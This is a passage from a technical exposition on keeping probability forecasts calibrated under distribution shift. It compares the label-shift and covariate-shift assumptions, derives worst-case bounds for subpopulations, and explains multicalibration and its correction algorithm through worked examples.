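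Still, label shift is usually easier to work with. For yes-or-no labels, the user has to estimate only one number, r_Q, whereas covariate shift requires a density ratio for every possible x.

### How well the label-shift correction works

In *LaSCal* (2024), Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues use the label shift assumption to estimate calibration error on an unlabelled target. For each bin of forecasts, they multiply the number of source positives by the estimated weight and divide by the number of target cases, adjusting for sample size. This estimates the target's share of positives in that bin, which they compare with the forecast. They then choose the temperature that minimizes the estimated error.

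They tested this on source data in which some categories were much rarer than others and target data in which all were equally common. Their calibration error sums squared gaps over the categories, so it is not comparable with the percentages above. The figures here are averages over four networks for each dataset.

| Dataset | No recalibration | Temperature scaling on source | Park and colleagues' weighting | TransCal | LaSCal |
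|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 categories) | 70.5 | 28.5 | 25.1 | 56.4 | 5.9 |
| Amazon (star ratings of reviews) | 19.2 | 6.1 | 4.0 | 10.3 | 3.4 |
| iWildCam (animals at camera traps) | 19.4 | 17.3 | 17.8 | 14.7 | 14.7 |

LaSCal's large improvement on CIFAR-100 deserves some suspicion. Popordanoska and colleagues note that their method chose a much higher temperature there than the others did, and they suspect the optimisation process is the cause. A high temperature pushes all forecasts towards 1% for each of the 100 categories. If the categories are equally common in the target, a predictor that always answered 1% would have no calibration error, so some of the improvement may come from forecasts that give users very little information. On the Amazon reviews, a method that recalibrates on the source and then estimates the label shares by maximum likelihood did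 slightly better than LaSCal, with an error of 3.1. On the camera-trap images, TransCal, a method designed for covariate shift, did as well as LaSCal.

The estimate of the error is more convincing than the comparison of methods. Popordanoska and colleagues trained on lymph node images with five negatives (no tumour) for every positive, and varied the target from that ratio to four positives for every negative. Their label-free estimate stayed close to the error measured with labels, though it became noisier as the shift grew. It was too high with 1,000 cases, and they suggest about 4,000 are needed. They also warn that the weights are unreliable for categories with few source cases.

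A user who can accept prediction sets instead of probabilities does not need to estimate r_Q. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a method that sets a separate threshold for each label, so that the sets contain the true label in, say, 90% of positive cases and 90% of negative ones. Coverage is then 90% at every base rate, though the sets tend to be larger. Without such an adjustment, coverage can fall too. In simulations with numerical outcomes and a known shift, Choi (2026) found in *Conformal Bayes under Label Shift* that the coverage of uncorrected 90% intervals dropped to 83.9%, and that weighting restored it.

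### The same data under both assumptions

Each procedure works when its assumption holds, but the data may fit both assumptions, as the hospital's January records did. We can compare the procedures in that situation using a simpler example with a single feature X, which is 0 or 1. In the source, half of the cases are positive, and X = 1 for 80% of the positives and 20% of the negatives. So η is 0.8 when X = 1 and 0.2 when X = 0, and the two values of X are equally common. In the target, X = 1 for 68% of cases, and no labels are available.

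Under covariate shift, the probabilities remain 0.8 and 0.2, and the share of positives is 0.68 × 0.8 + 0.32 × 0.2 = 0.608. Under label shift, the base rate must satisfy 0.68 = 0.8 r_Q + 0.2 (1 − r_Q), so r_Q = 0.8. The Bayes correction then uses the weights w₁ = 1.6 and w₀ = 0.4, so it multiplies all odds by 4.

| | Source | Target under covariate shift | Target under label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
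| Chance of a positive when X = 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Chance of a positive when X = 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Share of positives | 0.50 | 0.608 | 0.80 |

Someone who assumes covariate shift when label shift holds will forecast 0.8 and 0.2. These forecasts are too low by 0.141 for 68% of the cases and by 0.3 for the rest, which makes a calibration error of 0.192. The opposite mistake produces the same calibration error. A user who knows that one of the two assumptions holds, but not which, can forecast the midpoints, 0.87 and 0.35, and limit the error to 0.096 in either case. No method can guarantee a smaller error, because 0.096 is half the difference between the two base rates.

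Repeating the Bayes correction leads from the covariate shift answer to the label shift answer. If the user starts from the source's base rate of 0.5, the first average over the target is 0.608, which is the answer under covariate shift. The next estimates are 0.675 and 0.716, and they keep rising towards 0.8, the answer under label shift.

Garg and colleagues' example with two bell curves has the same structure, but with a continuous feature. To estimate a classifier's error rate on the target, we weight each mistake on the source by w(x) under covariate shift, and by the density ratio for its label under label shift. Garg and colleagues state that the two estimates differ for every classifier. This is slightly too strong, because if positives and negatives are equally common in the source, a classifier with its threshold halfway between the two curves has the same error rate under both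 assumptions. Similarly, in the 68% example, the classifier that answers yes whenever X = 1 is right for 80% of target cases under either assumption, so we could learn which assumption holds from the base rate but not from this classifier's accuracy.

Tasche discusses a broader assumption called factorizable joint shift, under which the density ratio is the product of a factor that depends on the features and a factor that depends on the label. In our example, this means all odds change by a common factor k. Covariate shift is the case k = 1 and label shift is the case k = 4, but every other positive k fits the data equally well. An outside estimate of the base rate would determine k. If 70% of target cases are positive, for instance, k is about 1.85 and the right forecasts are about 0.88 and 0.32.

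### When each assumption is plausible

If the data can't be used to tell which assumption holds, the user has to choose based on knowledge of how the features and labels arise. Podkopaev and Ramdas connect the choice to the direction of causation. Covariate shift is a natural assumption when the features cause the label. Suppose a predictor uses years of smoking to forecast lung disease. A town with more heavy smokers has a different mix of patients, but that alone gives no reason to expect a different risk for someone who has smoked for twenty years. Label shift is a natural assumption when the label causes the features, as pneumonia causes a cough.

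The covariate shift assumption can fail even when the features are causes, if the predictor leaves out an important cause. Suppose it uses age but not smoking, and that 60-year-olds have a 30% risk if they smoke and a 10% risk if they don't. If 20% of 60-year-olds smoke in the source and 50% in the target, their average risk rises from 14% to 20%. The risks for smokers and non-smokers are the same as before, but η, which here depends only on age, has changed. Weighting the source by age cannot correct for this change, and a user who sees only ages cannot detect it.

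The label shift assumption fails when something changes how often features occur among positive or negative cases. Suppose that 1% of January's patients have pneumonia, and that colds have raised the share of the other patients who cough from 9% to 20%. About 20.7% of all patients now cough. A hospital that assumes label shift will calculate r_Q = (0.207 − 0.09)/0.81 and conclude that more than 14% of its patients have pneumonia, because it attributes the extra coughing to pneumonia instead of colds.

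Sometimes the target's features do show that label shift is the wrong assumption. Under label shift, their distribution must be a mixture of the feature distributions of the source's positive and negative cases. In the 68% example, X = 1 must therefore occur in 20% to 80% of target cases, and a share of 85% would rule label shift out. Tasche gives a more realistic example of a bank with 17 rating grades, a default rate of 1% in the source and an expected rate of 5% in the target. The target's grade distribution is not such a mixture. When he applies the Bayes correction with r_Q = 5%, the corrected forecasts average 6%, so if the expected rate is right, the calibration error is at least 0.01. Another warning sign is that the corrected forecasts imply a 93% chance that a random defaulter has a riskier grade than a random non-defaulter (counting ties as half), compared with 80% in the source.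 Label shift would leave this figure unchanged.

Many predictors use both causes and effects of the label. For example, a pneumonia predictor might use a patient's age, which affects the risk of disease, and whether they cough, which results from it. If the target's patients are older and an outbreak is also under way, covariate shift and label shift may both fail to hold. A user can instead assume an upper bound on the density ratio, without specifying whether the ratio depends on the features, the label or something unrecorded. This is equivalent to assuming that the target is a subpopulation of the source.

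## Assuming that the target is a subpopulation of the source

In the example with two kinds of case, the source is split equally between kind a, with 90% positives, and kind b, with 10%, so forecasting 0.5 for everyone is perfectly calibrated. If the target consists entirely of kind a, the same forecast has a calibration error of 0.4, even though half the source is kind a. Assuming that the target is a subpopulation of the source still helps, but how much depends on how its cases are selected.

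### Mixtures and bounded density ratios

The target is a *subpopulation of mass γ* if the source is a mixture

P = γQ + (1 − γ)Q′

of the target Q and some other distribution Q′, which describes the remaining cases. Since γQ is only part of P, no case can be more than 1/γ times as common in the target as in the source. The reverse also holds. If the density ratio w never exceeds 1/γ, then subtracting γQ from P leaves no negative amounts, and dividing the remainder by 1 − γ gives a valid Q′. Assuming that the target is a subpopulation of mass γ is therefore the same as assuming that w is at most 1/γ. Here w compares whole cases, features and label together.

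A subpopulation in this sense need not be a recognizable group. The patients of the target clinic, where pensioners are three times as common as at the source clinic, are a subpopulation of mass 1/3, consisting of every pensioner at the source and a random sixth of everyone else there. The hospital's January patients are a subpopulation of mass 0.02 of its August patients, consisting of everyone with pneumonia and about 1.9% of the others.

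A smaller γ makes the assumption weaker because it allows larger density ratios. With γ = 1, the target must be identical to the source, and as γ approaches 0, the assumption allows almost any target that overlaps with the source. A low value is the safer choice for a user who is unsure of the mass.

The assumption guarantees overlap, because a group that makes up a share m of the source makes up at most m/γ of the target. This rules out the earlier example, with a source of patients under 60 and a target of patients over 60. The assumption also limits how much precision is lost by weighting. The average of w² over the source is at most 1/γ, so by the usual rule of thumb, n weighted source cases are as informative as at least γn target cases. For the two clinics, the rule gives n/2, which is better than the guaranteed n/3. The finite-sample bound that Gupta and colleagues prove for weighted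 bins also requires w to stay above some positive number. The assumption doesn't guarantee this, because a subpopulation may leave out some source cases altogether, and w is zero for those cases.

In the literature, *subpopulation shift* often has a narrower meaning. In *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026), the population consists of fixed groups, and only their proportions change. If the smallest group makes up 10% of the source, it can grow at most tenfold, so every such target has a mass of at least 0.1. But papers differ on what may define a group and whether the training data record it, and these differences matter more for calibration than the value of γ does. *Change is Hard* (2023) allows groups that depend on the label as well as on other attributes, and *ProME* (2026) considers training data that do not record each case's group.

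The assumption can take three forms. In the first, the target belongs to a limited family of feature-defined subpopulations that the user lists in advance. In the second, it can be any feature-defined subpopulation of mass at least γ. In the third, it is a latent subpopulation, whose membership can depend on the label or on something unobserved.

### How badly source calibration can fail

Under any of these versions, a predictor that is perfectly calibrated on the source has a calibration error of at most 1 − γ on a subpopulation of mass γ.

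To prove this, take a forecast p that a share m of the source receives, and suppose that the subpopulation contains a share s of the source from among these cases. Because the predictor is calibrated, pm of the source consists of positives with this forecast. The subpopulation's part contains at most that many positives, and also at most s. The forecast leads us to expect ps. The surplus is therefore at most

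min(s, pm) − ps.

As p increases, the surplus rises until p = s/m, where it equals s − s²/m, and then falls. Exchanging positives and negatives gives the same limit for a shortage.

Next we add up these limits over all forecasts. The values of s add up to γ and the values of m add up to 1, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

γ² = (Σ s)² ≤ (Σ s²/m)(Σ m) = Σ s²/m.

The total is therefore at most γ − γ². This counts gaps as shares of the whole source. To get the average gap within the subpopulation we divide by γ:

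CE_Q(f) ≤ (γ − γ²)/γ = 1 − γ.

Some predictors reach this bound exactly. Suppose that a disease affects everyone with a certain gene variant and nobody else, that 10% of the source carries the variant, and that the predictor forecasts 0.1 for every patient. The predictor is perfectly calibrated on the source, but its calibration error on the carriers is 0.9. The carriers are a feature-defined subpopulation of mass 0.1 if the records include the gene test. The forecast of 0.5 in the opening example had an error of 0.4, close to the bound of 0.5 for that case.

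Source calibration is therefore nearly enough when γ is close to 1. If the target is 95% of the source, the calibration error is at most 0.05. When γ is below 1/2, the bound is above 1/2, so always forecasting 0.5 gives a better worst-case guarantee. If the predictor has a calibration error of ε on the source instead of zero, the bound rises by up to ε/γ, because the target may consist mainly of the cases where the predictor is most miscalibrated.

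### A family fixed in advance

Suppose the user can list the subpopulations that might become the target, and that membership in each depends only on the features. A hospital company might list men, women, several age bands and the districts it may expand into. A predictor can then be calibrated on all of them at once using only source labels. Inside a feature-defined subpopulation, η(x) is the same as in the rest of the source, so source patients whose features place them in the subpopulation are as informative as target patients.

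The simplest method puts two source patients in the same cell if they belong to exactly the same groups on the list. It then predicts, for each patient, the share of positives in that patient's cell. Every group on the list consists of whole cells, so apart from sampling error, the predictor is calibrated on every group and on any mixture of the groups. But ten overlapping groups can produce 1,024 cells, many of them almost empty. Multicalibration algorithms avoid splitting the data this finely.

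In practice the lists of groups are short. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) evaluates predictors of toxicity on 447,998 comments with 13 groups, defined by the gender, religion, race or sexual orientation that a comment mentions. It also warns that averaging a group's error over the whole source can hide large errors in small groups. If a group makes up 1% of the source and its forecasts are off by 0.4, it adds only 0.004 to the average. Dividing by the group's mass gives 0.4, the error if that group became the target. A tolerance of α on a group's contribution to the average therefore allows an error of up to α/γ within a group of mass γ.

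Checking calibration in a small group also takes a lot of data. A standard error of 0.05 can require 100 cases from the group. If the group makes up 1% of the source, the user needs about 10,000 labelled source cases to find that many, and about 100,000 to check ten equally common forecasts separately. These figures agree with *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), which reports that methods of this kind typically need tens or hundreds of thousands of samples for a statistical guarantee.

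The user does not always have to observe who belongs to which group. Dai, Haghtalab and Zhao (2024), in *Learning With Multi-Group Guarantees For Clusterable Subpopulations*, consider populations made up of overlapping clusters, such as bell curves, where the features show only how likely a case is to come from each cluster. Given the features, the cluster gives no further information about the label, so η is still the same in every cluster. Cases arrive one at a time, and the method keeps its forecasts calibrated for all plausible ways of dividing the population, without first working out which one is right. Its total error over T cases grows like √T. A method that finds the clusters before predicting has an error that grows like T^(2/3), and it needs well-separated clusters. Ignoring constants, the average error after a million cases would be 0.001 for their method and 0.01 for the alternative.

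Calibration on a family of groups fixed in advance gives no guarantee for targets outside the family, even for the overlap of two groups in it. Suppose older women and younger men have a risk of 0.9, older men and younger women have a risk of 0.1, and all four groups are equally common. A forecast of 0.5 for everyone is perfectly calibrated for men, women, older patients and younger patients, but its calibration error on older women is 0.4.

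### Every feature-defined subpopulation

A natural response is to drop the list and require a small calibration error on every feature-defined subpopulation of mass at least γ. This amounts to assuming covariate shift with a density ratio of at most 1/γ, without knowing the ratio. A user with unlabelled target cases needs less, because they can estimate w and calibrate for that target. The stronger requirement is for users who have no target data or want one predictor for many targets.

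If we know η, the requirement is easy to meet, because forecasting η(x) gives zero calibration error on every feature-defined subpopulation. Predictors that are far from η cannot meet it. Suppose that f has a calibration error of at most ε on every feature-defined subpopulation of mass at least γ. The cases for which η(x) is more than ε above f(x) form a feature-defined subpopulation. Within it, the share of positives at every forecast value is more than ε above the forecast, so the calibration error is more than ε and the subpopulation's mass must be below γ. The same argument applies to the cases for which η(x) is more than ε below f(x). So f is within ε of η except on a mass of less than 2γ.

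With γ = 0.05 and ε = 0.02, for example, the predictor has to be within 2 percentage points of the true conditional probability η for more than 90% of the source. It can therefore rarely give the same prediction to cases with clearly different probabilities, so the user has to estimate η itself.

### Why finite data do not reveal η

If patient records have 40 yes-or-no entries and all of the roughly one trillion combinations are equally common, the chance that any two patients in a source sample of 100,000 have the same record is below 0.5%. Suppose first that a separate coin flip decides each patient's label, so η is 0.5 for everyone. Now suppose instead that a single coin flip for each possible record decides the label of every patient with that record. The features then determine the label, and η is always 0 or 1.

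As long as no record repeats, the sample in both worlds is a list of different records with random labels. In the world of coin-flip patients, forecasting 0.5 is perfect. In the other world, about half of the records are always positive and the other half always negative, and both halves are feature-defined subpopulations. The sample doesn't show which half a new record belongs to, so a method's average forecast q is practically the same in both halves. The errors on the two halves are then 1 − q and q, which add up to 1 as in the original two worlds, so one of them is at least 1/2. Therefore, for γ just below 1/2, no method can guarantee a calibration error noticeably below 1/2 on every feature-defined subpopulation of mass at least γ, even though the source and target now overlap perfectly and η never changes.

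Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proves a related result about intervals meant to contain η(x). Suppose no single feature value has a positive probability, as with continuous measurements, and a procedure's intervals contain η(x) at least 90% of the time on every distribution. Then they must also contain the label at least 90% of the time. The label is 0 or 1, so the intervals cannot stay close to 0.5 even if η is 0.5 everywhere. In that case their average length is at least 0.9, regardless of the sample size.

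Few people would expect risk to jump between 0 and 1 whenever one entry in a record changes. A user who assumes that η changes smoothly can learn about a patient from similar patients, but this takes a lot of data when there are many features. Barber gives the best possible rate for functions of known smoothness. At that rate, if η changes at most in proportion to the distance between two feature values, halving the error takes about 8 times as many cases with one feature and about 4,000 times as many with ten. A fixed family avoids this problem because it requires only averages over large groups, which we can estimate even if no two cases are alike.

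### Randomised forecasts

*Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (Zhao, Ma and Ermon, 2020) studies calibration on every sufficiently large subpopulation defined by features, which it calls *adversarial group calibration*. The labels are numbers, such as a neighbourhood's crime rate, and each forecast is a distribution over possible values. A forecaster is calibrated on a group if the outcome falls below the forecast's 10% point in 10% of the group's cases, below its median in 50%, and so on. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated and actual percentages.

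For forecasters that do not use randomness, they prove that no test on finite data can verify this property. If a test sometimes approves a forecaster on some population in which feature values never repeat, then there is another population where the test approves it at least as often, but where the forecaster has an error of at least 1/8 on some group containing half of the cases. The proof uses the same idea as the two worlds of patient records. In the second population, the features determine the outcome, so they also determine whether it falls above or below the median of its forecast. One of these two groups contains at least half of the cases. Since no test on finite data can verify the property, no learning method can guarantee it either.

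The forecaster can then use a random number. For each case it draws r between 0 and 1 and aims to issue a distribution in which the true outcome sits at quantile r. When r is 0.1, most of the forecast should lie above the outcome, and when r is 0.9, most of it should lie below. Over many draws the outcome then falls equally often in every part of the forecast, for each individual case and not just on average over a group. One label per case is enough to check how close the outcome was to the intended quantile, so the user can train for this condition and test it.

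Individual calibration implies calibration on groups. Zhao and colleagues prove that if the calibration error is at most ε for all but a share δ of cases, then it is at most ε + δ/γ on every group that is defined by features and makes up a share γ of the population, where γ > δ. For example, with ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.01, the error is at most 0.07 on any such group that makes up a fifth of the population.

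This approach makes the forecasts less informative. A forecaster can satisfy the condition perfectly without using any information about the case, by issuing a distribution so wide that all plausible outcomes lie near the same percentile. The training method therefore balances calibration against *sharpness*, which means concentrating the forecast near the outcome. According to the paper, the approach is most useful when the features nearly determine the outcome. Noisy outcomes require much wider forecasts. The forecasts must also stay random, because averaging many of them for the same case gives a stable forecast but loses the guarantee.

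In an experiment on crime rates in American communities, giving more weight to individual calibration almost always reduced the error on the worst-calibrated fifth of the test data, but made the predictions less sharp. Ordinary recalibration after training improved calibration on the whole population but not on the worst groups. Among groups that are easy to describe, ordinary training produced the worst calibration for communities where the shares of black residents and of homes with fewer than three bedrooms were both above the median.

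They also simulated a bank whose customers could learn to exploit its mistakes. The individually calibrated forecaster earned the bank less than an ordinarily trained one when customers applied at random, but more when customers applied only if they expected to benefit. This illustrates the trade-off reasonably well, since the user gives up some performance on the source in return for protection against an unfavourable target.

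Zhao and colleagues leave yes-or-no labels to future work. Randomisation does not help with such labels under the definition of calibration error used for them here. Among cases with the same features x, the share of positives is η(x) regardless of the random forecast each case receives, so a random forecast is right for all of them only if it always equals η(x). Zhao and colleagues' definition for numerical outcomes is easier to satisfy because it pools all the forecasts a case might receive.

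### Latent subpopulations

Many ordinary shifts produce subpopulations that the model's features do not define. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) gives a clinical example. It trains a model on all patients without including hypoxia (a shortage of oxygen) at or before admission as an input. The model is much less well calibrated on the patients with hypoxia, and at some decision thresholds, using it for them is worse than using no model. A more cautious threshold, which allows for calibration error, removes nearly all of this harm without changing the forecasts. A hospital that admits mostly patients with hypoxia serves a latent subpopulation, because the model's inputs do not record the condition that defines it.

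On a latent subpopulation, η may differ from the source's, so calibration again cannot be fully guaranteed. Suppose that the features contain no information about the label and that half of the source is positive. With γ = 0.8, the target is 80 out of every 100 source cases. If it includes all 50 positives, its share of positives is 50/80 = 0.625, and if it leaves out 20 of them, the share is 30/80 = 0.375. The features do not distinguish these two cases. The unavoidable calibration error is therefore half the difference between the two shares, or 0.125, and forecasting 0.5 achieves it. With γ = 0.5, the target can consist entirely of positives or entirely of negatives, and the unavoidable error is 1/2, the same as with no assumption.

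In general, the target's positives cannot outnumber the source's, so γ r_Q ≤ r_P, and the same applies to the negatives. This gives

1 − (1 − r_P)/γ ≤ r_Q ≤ r_P/γ,

where we replace a lower limit below 0 with 0 and an upper limit above 1 with 1. The table shows the results when the features are uninformative.

| γ | Possible base rates, source 50% positive | Unavoidable error | Possible base rates, source 2% positive | Unavoidable error |
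|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.474 to 0.526 | 0.026 | 0 to 0.021 | 0.011 |
| 0.8 | 0.375 to 0.625 | 0.125 | 0 to 0.025 | 0.013 |
| 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0 to 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.1 |

For rare outcomes, the absolute error stays small even when the target is a smaller fraction of the source, but it can be large relative to the outcome's frequency. If γ = 0.5 and the outcome's rate in the source is 2%, its rate in the target may be anywhere from 0% to 4%.

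These limits go back to Horowitz and Manski's *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data* (1995), which showed that a data set mixing the population of interest with erroneous records can limit the population's average without determining it. According to *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), the limits are informative whenever the probability of contamination is below one. This fits outcomes with no natural maximum, where any finite limit adds information, but for a yes-or-no outcome the limits may be 0 and 1, which add none. *Horowitz-Manski-Lee Bounds with Multilayered Sample Selection* (2024) extends the calculation to mixtures with more than two parts, where the limits for separate parts may not be attainable together. For example, if half the cases in a source are positive and the source consists of two hidden parts of equal size, either part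 could be entirely positive, but not both.

The worst case can be much worse than what actually happens. In the earlier example of a predictor that uses age but not smoking, smokers are 2.5 times as common in the target as in the source, so the target is a subpopulation of mass 0.4. The average risk in the source is 14%, so if we knew only the mass, we would have to allow for any average risk in the target from 0 to 35%. The actual risk in the target is 20%. Someone who knew that only smoking had changed could have ruled out most of the range.

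Informative features also reduce the unavoidable error. In the example with kinds a and b, if γ = 0.8 and the target's features show that the two kinds are still equally common, the target includes 40 of every 50 source cases of each kind. For kind a, those 50 cases are 45 positives and 5 negatives, so between 35 and 40 of the 40 included are positive, which is 87.5% to 100%. For kind b the range is 0 to 12.5%. Forecasting the midpoints, 0.9375 and 0.0625, guarantees a calibration error of at most 0.0625, half the bound with uninformative features, and no method can guarantee less. If the mix of kinds changes, the same calculation applies to each kind with γ replaced by γw(x), the fraction of that kind's source cases that the target includes. A kind that the target includes in full therefore keeps its η, but one that the target mostly leaves out could have almost any share of positives.

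If the features determine the label completely, a latent subpopulation cannot change the label's distribution given the features, so forecasting η is perfectly calibrated. But a user with finite data may not be able to learn η. In the world where every record has a fixed label, each latent subpopulation is also feature-defined, so when records never repeat, the limit of 0.125 for γ = 0.8 also applies to feature-defined subpopulations.

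Other assumptions can narrow the range. *Confidence-Based Model Selection* (Chen, Lee et al., 2023) studies hidden groups whose proportions change, and assumes that the overall share of each label stays the same. This fixes the base rate, so always forecasting that rate is calibrated on the target, but more informative forecasts may still be miscalibrated. In the paper's example, photographs of cows usually show grass and those of camels usually show sand. Suppose that half of the animals are cows, and that 90% of the cows and 10% of the camels stand on grass. A predictor that uses only the background will forecast a 90% chance of a cow on grass and 10% on sand. If cows and camels are equally common on each background in the target, this predictor's calibration error is 0.4, while a forecast of 0.5 for every photograph has no calibration error.

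### Controlling the worst-case loss

Another approach is to train the predictor for the worst subpopulation directly. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, minimise the largest average loss over all feature-defined subpopulations of mass at least γ. (They call these subpopulations latent because nobody knows which one will matter, but membership depends only on the features.) If L(x) is the predictor's expected loss on cases with features x, the largest average is

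min over t of { t + E_P[max(L(X) − t, 0)] / γ }.

This is the average of L over the worst share γ of the source. For example, if L is 1 for 10% of cases and 0.2 for the rest, half of the worst fifth has a loss of 1 and half has a loss of 0.2, so the average loss is 0.6.

A simpler version of the method uses the loss on each individual case instead of L, which also protects against latent subpopulations. Duchi and colleagues argue that this is often too pessimistic because it concentrates on cases whose loss is high by chance. Suppose every case has a 30% chance of being positive and the predictor forecasts 0.3. Its average squared error is 0.21 on every feature-defined subpopulation. On the positive cases alone it is 0.49, but no predictor could have identified those cases without knowing their labels.

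L depends on η, so using it brings back the problem of features that never repeat. If several people label the same item, the user can average their labels. Otherwise the method assumes that L changes smoothly with the features, and the guaranteed rate of convergence becomes very slow when there are many features. The method did better in simulations than that guarantee suggests. The training data contained a 15% minority that followed a different pattern from the majority, and the method's worst-case loss stayed within 1.2 times that of an ideal model for every size of worst-off group evaluated. Ordinary training and the more pessimistic method did substantially worse on small groups. With 50 features, the new method needed more than about 1,000 cases to beat both.

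The paper also covers unobserved causes, such as income when predicting reoffending, if the user can limit how much these causes change the expected loss. A limit of zero gives the method for feature-defined subpopulations. As the limit grows, the method approaches the pessimistic one.

All these guarantees concern loss, and a predictor can have the lowest possible worst-case loss without being calibrated. Suppose that half of the source's patients have a 50% risk and the other half a 10% risk. Forecasting these risks gives an expected squared error of 0.25 for the first half and 0.09 for the second, so with γ = 0.5 the worst-case loss is 0.25. A forecast of 0.5 for everyone has a squared error of 0.25 for every patient, so its worst-case loss is the same. No predictor has a lower worst-case loss, but the constant forecast has a calibration error of 0.4 on the low-risk patients and 0.2 on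 the source as a whole.

The reason is that expected squared error has two parts:

L(x) = η(x)(1 − η(x)) + (f(x) − η(x))².

The expected squared loss has two parts, the unpredictability of the label and the error of the forecast, and only the second depends on the forecast. Minimising the worst-case loss therefore concentrates on the cases with the most unpredictable labels, and forecasts for easier cases can be wrong as long as their total loss does not exceed the worst case. A very low worst-case loss would be enough for calibration, because the calibration error is at most the square root of the average squared error. A loss of 0.01 limits the calibration error to 0.1, but a loss of 0.25 limits it only to 0.5, and when labels are noisy no amount of training will bring the loss close to zero.

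| Assumption about the target | What is achievable | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Any subpopulation of mass γ, using ordinary source calibration | An error of at most 1 − γ | A predictor that is calibrated on the source |
| One of a limited family of feature-defined subpopulations | Calibration on the whole family, up to sampling error | A list that includes the target, and enough labelled source cases from each subpopulation |
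| Any feature-defined subpopulation of mass at least γ | Calibration if the user can estimate η accurately; otherwise the unavoidable error can reach 1/2 | Features that repeat often, or a further assumption such as smoothness |
| Any latent subpopulation of mass at least γ | With uninformative features, an error of half the range of possible base rates: 0.125 for a half-positive source at γ = 0.8, and 1/2 at γ = 0.5 | A γ close to 1, a rare outcome, features that nearly determine the label, or further information about the target |

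## Making a predictor calibrated on many subpopulations at once

If a user can list the feature-defined groups that might become the target, they can calibrate on all of them by splitting the source into cells, but each added group may double the number of cells. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced multicalibration and an algorithm that avoids this splitting by correcting a predictor only where it is wrong. Their motive was fairness. For example, a lender could give every member of a poor community the community's average chance of repaying a loan. These forecasts are calibrated for the community as a whole but too low for its most creditworthy members. If the features identify those members, the lender can add them to the list as a separate group, and the forecasts must then be calibrated for them too.

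### The definition and what it guarantees

Call the cases in a group S that receive the same forecast v a *slice*. The *violation* of a slice is its share of the source multiplied by the gap between its share of positives and v. In symbols it is E_P[1_S(X) 1{f(X) = v}(Y − v)], where 1_S(X) is 1 for cases in S and 0 for all others, and 1{f(X) = v} is 1 for cases with the forecast v and 0 for all others. A predictor is multicalibrated with tolerance α if, for every group S in the family,

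Σ_v | E_P[1_S(X) 1{f(X) = v}(Y − v)] | ≤ α.

Suppose now that the target is one of these groups and that the group has mass γ. An average over the target is then the source's average over S divided by γ, which gives

CE_Q(f) = (1/γ) Σ_v | E_P[1_S(X) 1{f(X) = v}(Y − v)] | ≤ α/γ.

With α = 0.01, the calibration error on a group that makes up 5% of the source can be as high as 0.2. Lowering that maximum to 0.02 requires α = 0.001.

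Hébert-Johnson and colleagues build the group's size into the definition instead. They require the forecasts in every slice to be within ε of the slice's average risk, after setting aside at most a share ε of each group. This keeps the calibration error on every group below 2ε, whatever its size. Small groups are just as hard to handle under this definition, because they require more data.

The guarantee also covers some targets that are not on the list. If half of the target comes from a group of mass 0.05 and half from a group of mass 0.2, its calibration error is at most α/(2 × 0.05) + α/(2 × 0.2) = 12.5α. If the list includes the whole source, the guarantee also covers everyone outside a listed group of mass γ, with an error of at most 2α/(1 − γ), because the violations outside the group equal those on the whole source minus those on the group. The guarantee does not extend to overlaps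 between groups. A predictor can be calibrated on women and on older patients but wrong by 0.4 on older women, because older women are neither a mixture of the two groups nor a difference between them.

All of these are special cases of a statement about density ratios. Let h be any function of the features for which Σ_v |E_P[h(X) 1{f(X) = v}(Y − v)]| ≤ α. Under covariate shift, CE_Q(f) is the same sum with w in place of h. Replacing w by h + (w − h) and using the fact that |Y − v| is at most 1, we get

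CE_Q(f) ≤ α + E_P|w(X) − h(X)|.

For the two clinics, w is 3 for pensioners and 0.5 for everyone else, which is 0.5 for the whole source plus another 2.5 for pensioners. A predictor that is multicalibrated on the whole source and on pensioners has an error of at most 0.5α + 2.5α = 3α at the target clinic. But suppose the target clinic attracts older pensioners in particular, so that w is 4 for the older half of the pensioners and 2 for the younger half. The function h is then wrong by 1 for every pensioner, and pensioners are a fifth of the source, so this adds 0.2 to the bound.

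That figure overstates the added error if the forecasts are good. Because w and h depend only on the features, we can replace Y with η(X) before taking absolute values, so the added error is at most E_P[|w − h| |η − f|]. If the forecasts for pensioners are always within 0.1 of η, the bound falls from 0.2 to 0.02.

### The algorithm

The algorithm starts from any predictor, such as a constant forecast of 0.5, and repeats three steps:

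1. Audit the predictor by computing the violation of every slice from labelled source data.
2. Find the slice with the largest violation. If it is below a tolerance τ, stop.
3. Replace the forecast in that slice with the slice's actual share of positives.

In the example with two equally common kinds of case, 90% of kind a and 10% of kind b are positive. If the family consists of kind a, kind b and the whole source, the algorithm finishes after two corrections.

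| | Forecast for a | Forecast for b | Largest violation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| After correcting a | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.17 |
| After correcting b | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.09 |

At the start, the source as a whole has no violation because the surplus of positives in a cancels the shortage in b. The squared error E_P[(Y − f)²] cannot fall below 0.09, the amount due to the unpredictability of the labels. If the target consists entirely of kind a, the calibration error is now 0 instead of 0.4.

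The squared error also shows why the algorithm must stop. Take a slice with mass m and violation b, where |b| ≥ τ. Its forecast is off by b/m, so the correction adds b/m to v, and the squared error falls by

E_P[1_slice ((Y − v)² − (Y − v − b/m)²)] = 2(b/m)b − (b/m)²m = b²/m ≥ b² ≥ τ².

The last steps use m ≤ 1 and |b| ≥ τ. In the table, the first correction has b = 0.2 and m = 0.5, so the squared error falls by 0.04/0.5 = 0.08. The squared error starts at 1 or less and never becomes negative, so the algorithm makes at most 1/τ² corrections. If it starts from a constant 0.5, the squared error starts at 0.25, and the limit is 1/(4τ²). The argument does not depend on choosing the worst slice, and the original algorithm instead goes through the slices in turn and corrects any that is clearly wrong.

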